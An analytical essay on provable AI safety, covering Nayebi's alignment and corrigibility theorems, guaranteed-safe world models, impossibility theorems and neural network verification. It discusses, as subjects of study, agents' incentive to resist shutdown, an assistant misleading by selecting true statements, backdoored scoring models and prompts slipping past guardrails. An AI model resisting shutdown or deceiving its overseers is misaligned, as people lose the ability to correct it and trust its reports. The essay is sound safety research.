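Theorems about AI systems use properties that have exact definitions, and a harmful system can have any of these properties:

| Property | Where theorems use it | Harmful behaviour that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference function | Detecting and repairing backdoors | The reference rejects sound loan applications from one district, and the repaired model does the same |
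| Closeness to a demonstrator | Imitation learning that asks for help | The clerk pays forged invoices that look genuine, and so does the learner |
| Acceptance by a verifier | Models that prove their answers | A program sorts a customer list correctly, which is all the verifier checks, and also sends the list to a competitor |
| Rarity of a listed output | Estimates of how often a model fails | A system never designs a listed pathogen, but designs an unlisted variant that is just as deadly |

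Consensus sampling partly avoids this problem, because it needs no definition of harm. But if all the models that the operator assumes are safe recommend a drug whose dangers nobody has discovered, the combined system will recommend it too.

Developers can close some of these gaps by adding properties to check. For example, the verifier in the table could also require that the sorting program never opens a network connection. But this doesn't cover harms that nobody thought to list, so it matters how long the list would have to be.

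### How many values would a specification need?

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Aran Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a communication problem. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every state of a task, which has at most D states. The agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely. They exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates of every objective's expected value differ by at most ε.

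Aaronson proved in earlier work that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only about 1/(δε²) messages for one objective. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, however many states there are. Without shared beliefs, Nayebi's protocol takes up to about D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states. A task with 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100 states, so this limit exceeds 10^30. The theorem also assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and noiseless messages. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages may need exponentially more messages.

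These figures are upper bounds on the number of messages needed. The version of the paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in January 2026 also proves that, in the worst case, any protocol needs on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. Nayebi concludes that aligning an AI system with all human values is intractable.

The formula supports that conclusion less than it seems to. For two agents, a million separate values and ε at 1%, it comes to about 27 million bits, or just over three megabytes, ignoring an unspecified constant. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only if M, the number of values, is astronomically large, for example if every state of the world needs its own value. Another of his lower bounds grows with D, but it covers a narrower class of protocols. Both bounds describe the worst case, and real human values may overlap enough to need much less communication. Agreement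 is also a weak form of safety, since a person and an AI system can agree on a mistake.

### A shorter list: staying correctable

Nayebi recommends aiming for a small set of values that most people could accept. In the companion paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi chooses corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. An agent with a single reward for its task has a reason to resist shutdown whenever it expects more reward from continuing. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already presented a safety layer that removes this incentive, with a proof that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". Nayebi's design covers more, including honesty and side effects.

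In the basic version, the assistant has one action in mind. It can ask a person for permission, disable the off switch and act, or shut itself down. Its score is a weighted sum of five parts:

1. Deference: +1 for asking, −1 for acting or shutting down without asking.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the predicted chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
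4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how achievable various other goals are, as irreversible actions tend to do.
5. Usefulness: the value of the result for the task, between −B and B.

Suppose B is 1 and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. If the assistant acts without asking, it loses 20 points for deference. The most it could gain is 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for usefulness, a total of 19, so asking is always better. Nayebi proves that with suitable gaps between the weights, every optimal assistant asks first, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids side effects, and only then tries to be useful. This holds even if the person makes poor decisions.

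Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant can still do harm. For example, it could propose a ruinous investment and carry it out when a careless manager agrees. To guarantee a net benefit, he assumes that the person refuses any action that seems worse than shutting down, given the available information, and that shutting down does no harm on average. But the truthfulness score measures only whether each statement is true, so the assistant could still mislead the manager by choosing which true things to mention.

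In practice, a developer would have to train a model to estimate the score. The paper's abstract describes the permitted error as a mean squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the estimate to be within a fixed distance of the true score for every possible history. A scoring model with a backdoor, or one that fails on a single rare input, can have a tiny average error and still violate this assumption. When the assumption holds, the chance of a failure is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above and a typical setting for the impact penalty (0.5), the constant is 3.2. If the estimate is off by at most 0.01 and the assistant's planning loses at most 0.01, the chance of a failure is at most 16%.

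Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to any new agents that the assistant creates, provided they inherit its scoring rule. The theorem's conditions are very restrictive. The assistant values each later round at a fraction γ of the one before, and every safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the highest possible score for a round. The margin for low impact is always smaller than the low-impact weight, while the highest score is more than 4.5 times that weight. The theorem can therefore apply only if γ is below 0.1, which means a point in the next round counts for less than a tenth of a point now. Larger weights don't help, because the highest score grows with them.

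The limit on failures also grows by a factor of about 1/γ with each round, which multiplies the errors by more than a billion over ten rounds. The guarantee of a net benefit over many rounds holds only if the average usefulness in every safe round is at least B, the highest possible value, and even then it allows no error. The one-round theorem is a precise result about an idealised assistant, but the theorem for many rounds doesn't yet cover agents that plan ahead.

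### Proofs against a model of the world

A specification about outcomes also needs a description of how the world responds to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues call a system "guaranteed safe" if it has a world model, a safety specification written in terms of that model, and a verifier. The verifier must prove that the system meets the specification, or put a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

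Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and needs half a second to stop. In the world model, people can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. Under the specification, the robot must never be moving when it touches someone. A simple controller stops the robot whenever a person is within 2 metres. In half a second the robot covers at most 0.5 metres and the person at most 1 metre, so the robot always stops before they meet.

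This proof covers every way the person might move within the speed limit, so nobody has to predict what people will do. It also holds if a deceptive neural network plans the robot's route, because the controller can override the network. But a person running at 5 metres per second could reach the robot before it stopped. The specification covers only collisions, so the robot could still leave a box where someone will trip over it.

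Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the guarantee account for uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.1% at each step, a proof of safety over 100 steps supports about 90% confidence. Over 1,000 steps, that confidence falls to about 37%.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want secure hardware to enforce such proofs. Powerful chips would run only programs that carry a proof that they follow the rules, and machines that make DNA would require a proof of safety before each job. Finding these proofs might take a very capable AI system, but people wouldn't need to trust that system, because a 300-line program can check a proof.

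Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that formal proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the program was free of certain internal errors, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the risk of failure from 50% to 40%.

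Dickson considers biology far harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some viruses take years to do their damage. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain would take up over a million petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what such proofs would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

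One reader replied that Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower specifications, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens. That is feasible because it needs only a list of forbidden sequences, but it doesn't cover harmful sequences missing from the list. Omohundro defended the broader programme in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena and that engineers have formal models grounded in it. He said his main aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, for example by proving that no adversary of a certain kind can steal a cryptographic key.

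Another commenter accepted that programmers can prove that software meets its specification and resists attack, but doubted that anyone could prove it is no threat to other systems. An ordinary sequence of requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every such server.

Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. When proofs are easier to produce, verification becomes more practical wherever a precise specification exists, as one did for FlashProve's protocol. But someone would still have to model how a virus affects a human body and define harmful advice.

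### Do general impossibility theorems rule this out?

Rice's theorem (1953) establishes that no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether an agent will ever do harm. For any program P, one could build an agent that runs P and deletes a company's files if P finishes. The agent does harm exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Nayebi uses the same argument to show that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever stop being corrigible.

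The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that approves only some of the safe ones. For example, a checker could approve an agent only if its code has no instructions for deleting files and no way to run other code. Every agent it approves leaves existing files in place, but the checker also rejects many harmless ones. Omohundro answers critics who raise Turing's result by saying that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design theirs so that a proof is possible. Nayebi doubts that people will accept such limits on their agents, and prefers to check behaviour over a limited number of steps.

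Language models do a limited amount of computation for each token, so they always finish a reply of limited length. In principle, someone could test every possible input, but the calculation would take too long. Testing every combination of only 100 yes-or-no inputs would take about 40 trillion years at a billion tests a second.

Nayebi also claims that, for a limited number of steps, a randomised procedure can efficiently decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero. This is very unlikely to be true as stated. An agent could assign random values to the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if those values make the formula true. Deciding whether this agent is perfectly safe would require deciding whether any values make the formula true, which most computer scientists believe no efficient procedure can do for every formula. Random trials can show only that violations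 are rare.

More recently, Vassilev (2025) adapted Gödel's incompleteness theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* to argue that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. Under Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of mathematical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev's proof concerns statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer outputs the prompt x". Suppose a reliable checker could confirm such a statement for n equal to a million. A short program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that prompt. It would need about 20 bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so it would be much shorter than a million bits, contradicting the confirmed statement. There must therefore be prompts for which the statement is true but the checker can't confirm it.

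The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a system that accepts only 1,000 questions that people have approved rejects every other prompt, including all the ones in Vassilev's proof. His version for prompts of limited length has another flaw. In one of its two cases, the statement is false, and he counts the checker's failure to prove it as support for the theorem. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters is a better reason for doubt because it concerns the task that a filter performs, though it covers only filters that are much faster than the model.

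### The size of network that verification can handle

A tiny network with two ReLU units can take a number x between −1 and 1, apply one unit to x and the other to −x, and add their outputs. The result is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. A fast verifier that bounds each unit separately finds that each output is between 0 and 1, so it proves only that the sum is at most 2. To prove the correct limit of 1, the verifier has to consider positive and negative x separately, because one unit outputs 0 in each case.

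Each unit that may be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Good verifiers can avoid most of these cases, but not always. Aaronson notes that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network has any input that produces a given output, so an efficient method for all networks is unlikely to exist.

In 2017 a team at Stanford verified several properties of neural networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. One property was that a network never reports that the way is clear when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead within a certain distance. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, usually to certify robustness to small changes in a particular image. Llama 4 Maverick, the model used to demonstrate FlashProve, has 400 billion weights. A proof of inference is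 possible at that size because it covers only one calculation on one input, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every input in some range.

The usual property also suits images better than text. A picture of a cat still looks like a cat after every pixel changes slightly, but changing "now" to "not" can reverse an instruction. A verifier for language models would need a definition of which prompts should get similar answers, and no formula provides one.

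Some networks may be easier to verify because they are safe for a reason that people can find. Aaronson describes a conjecture by Paul Christiano about this. Take a network with 2n yes-or-no inputs and n numerical outputs, and call a result bad if all n numbers are negative. If the weights are random, each input setting gives a bad result with probability of about 1/2^n. There are 2^(2n) possible settings, so about 2^n of them should give bad results. A network with no bad results would be an extraordinary coincidence unless structure in its weights explained it. Christiano conjectures that every such network has a short explanation that a verifier can check efficiently, and that the verifier would wrongly accept at most about 1% of random networks. Aaronson doubts this because he thinks such a network may typically be safe for reasons that nobody can decipher, but neither of them has a proof.

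Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with safety proofs will generally not be neural networks. They would use a neural network to discover a method, then have AI tools turn the method into ordinary code and prove it correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as a Python program, and his team proved in the verification language Dafny that the method adds any two numbers correctly.

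Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition already has an exact definition. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he thinks developers offering only such software could not compete with those offering general-purpose AI.
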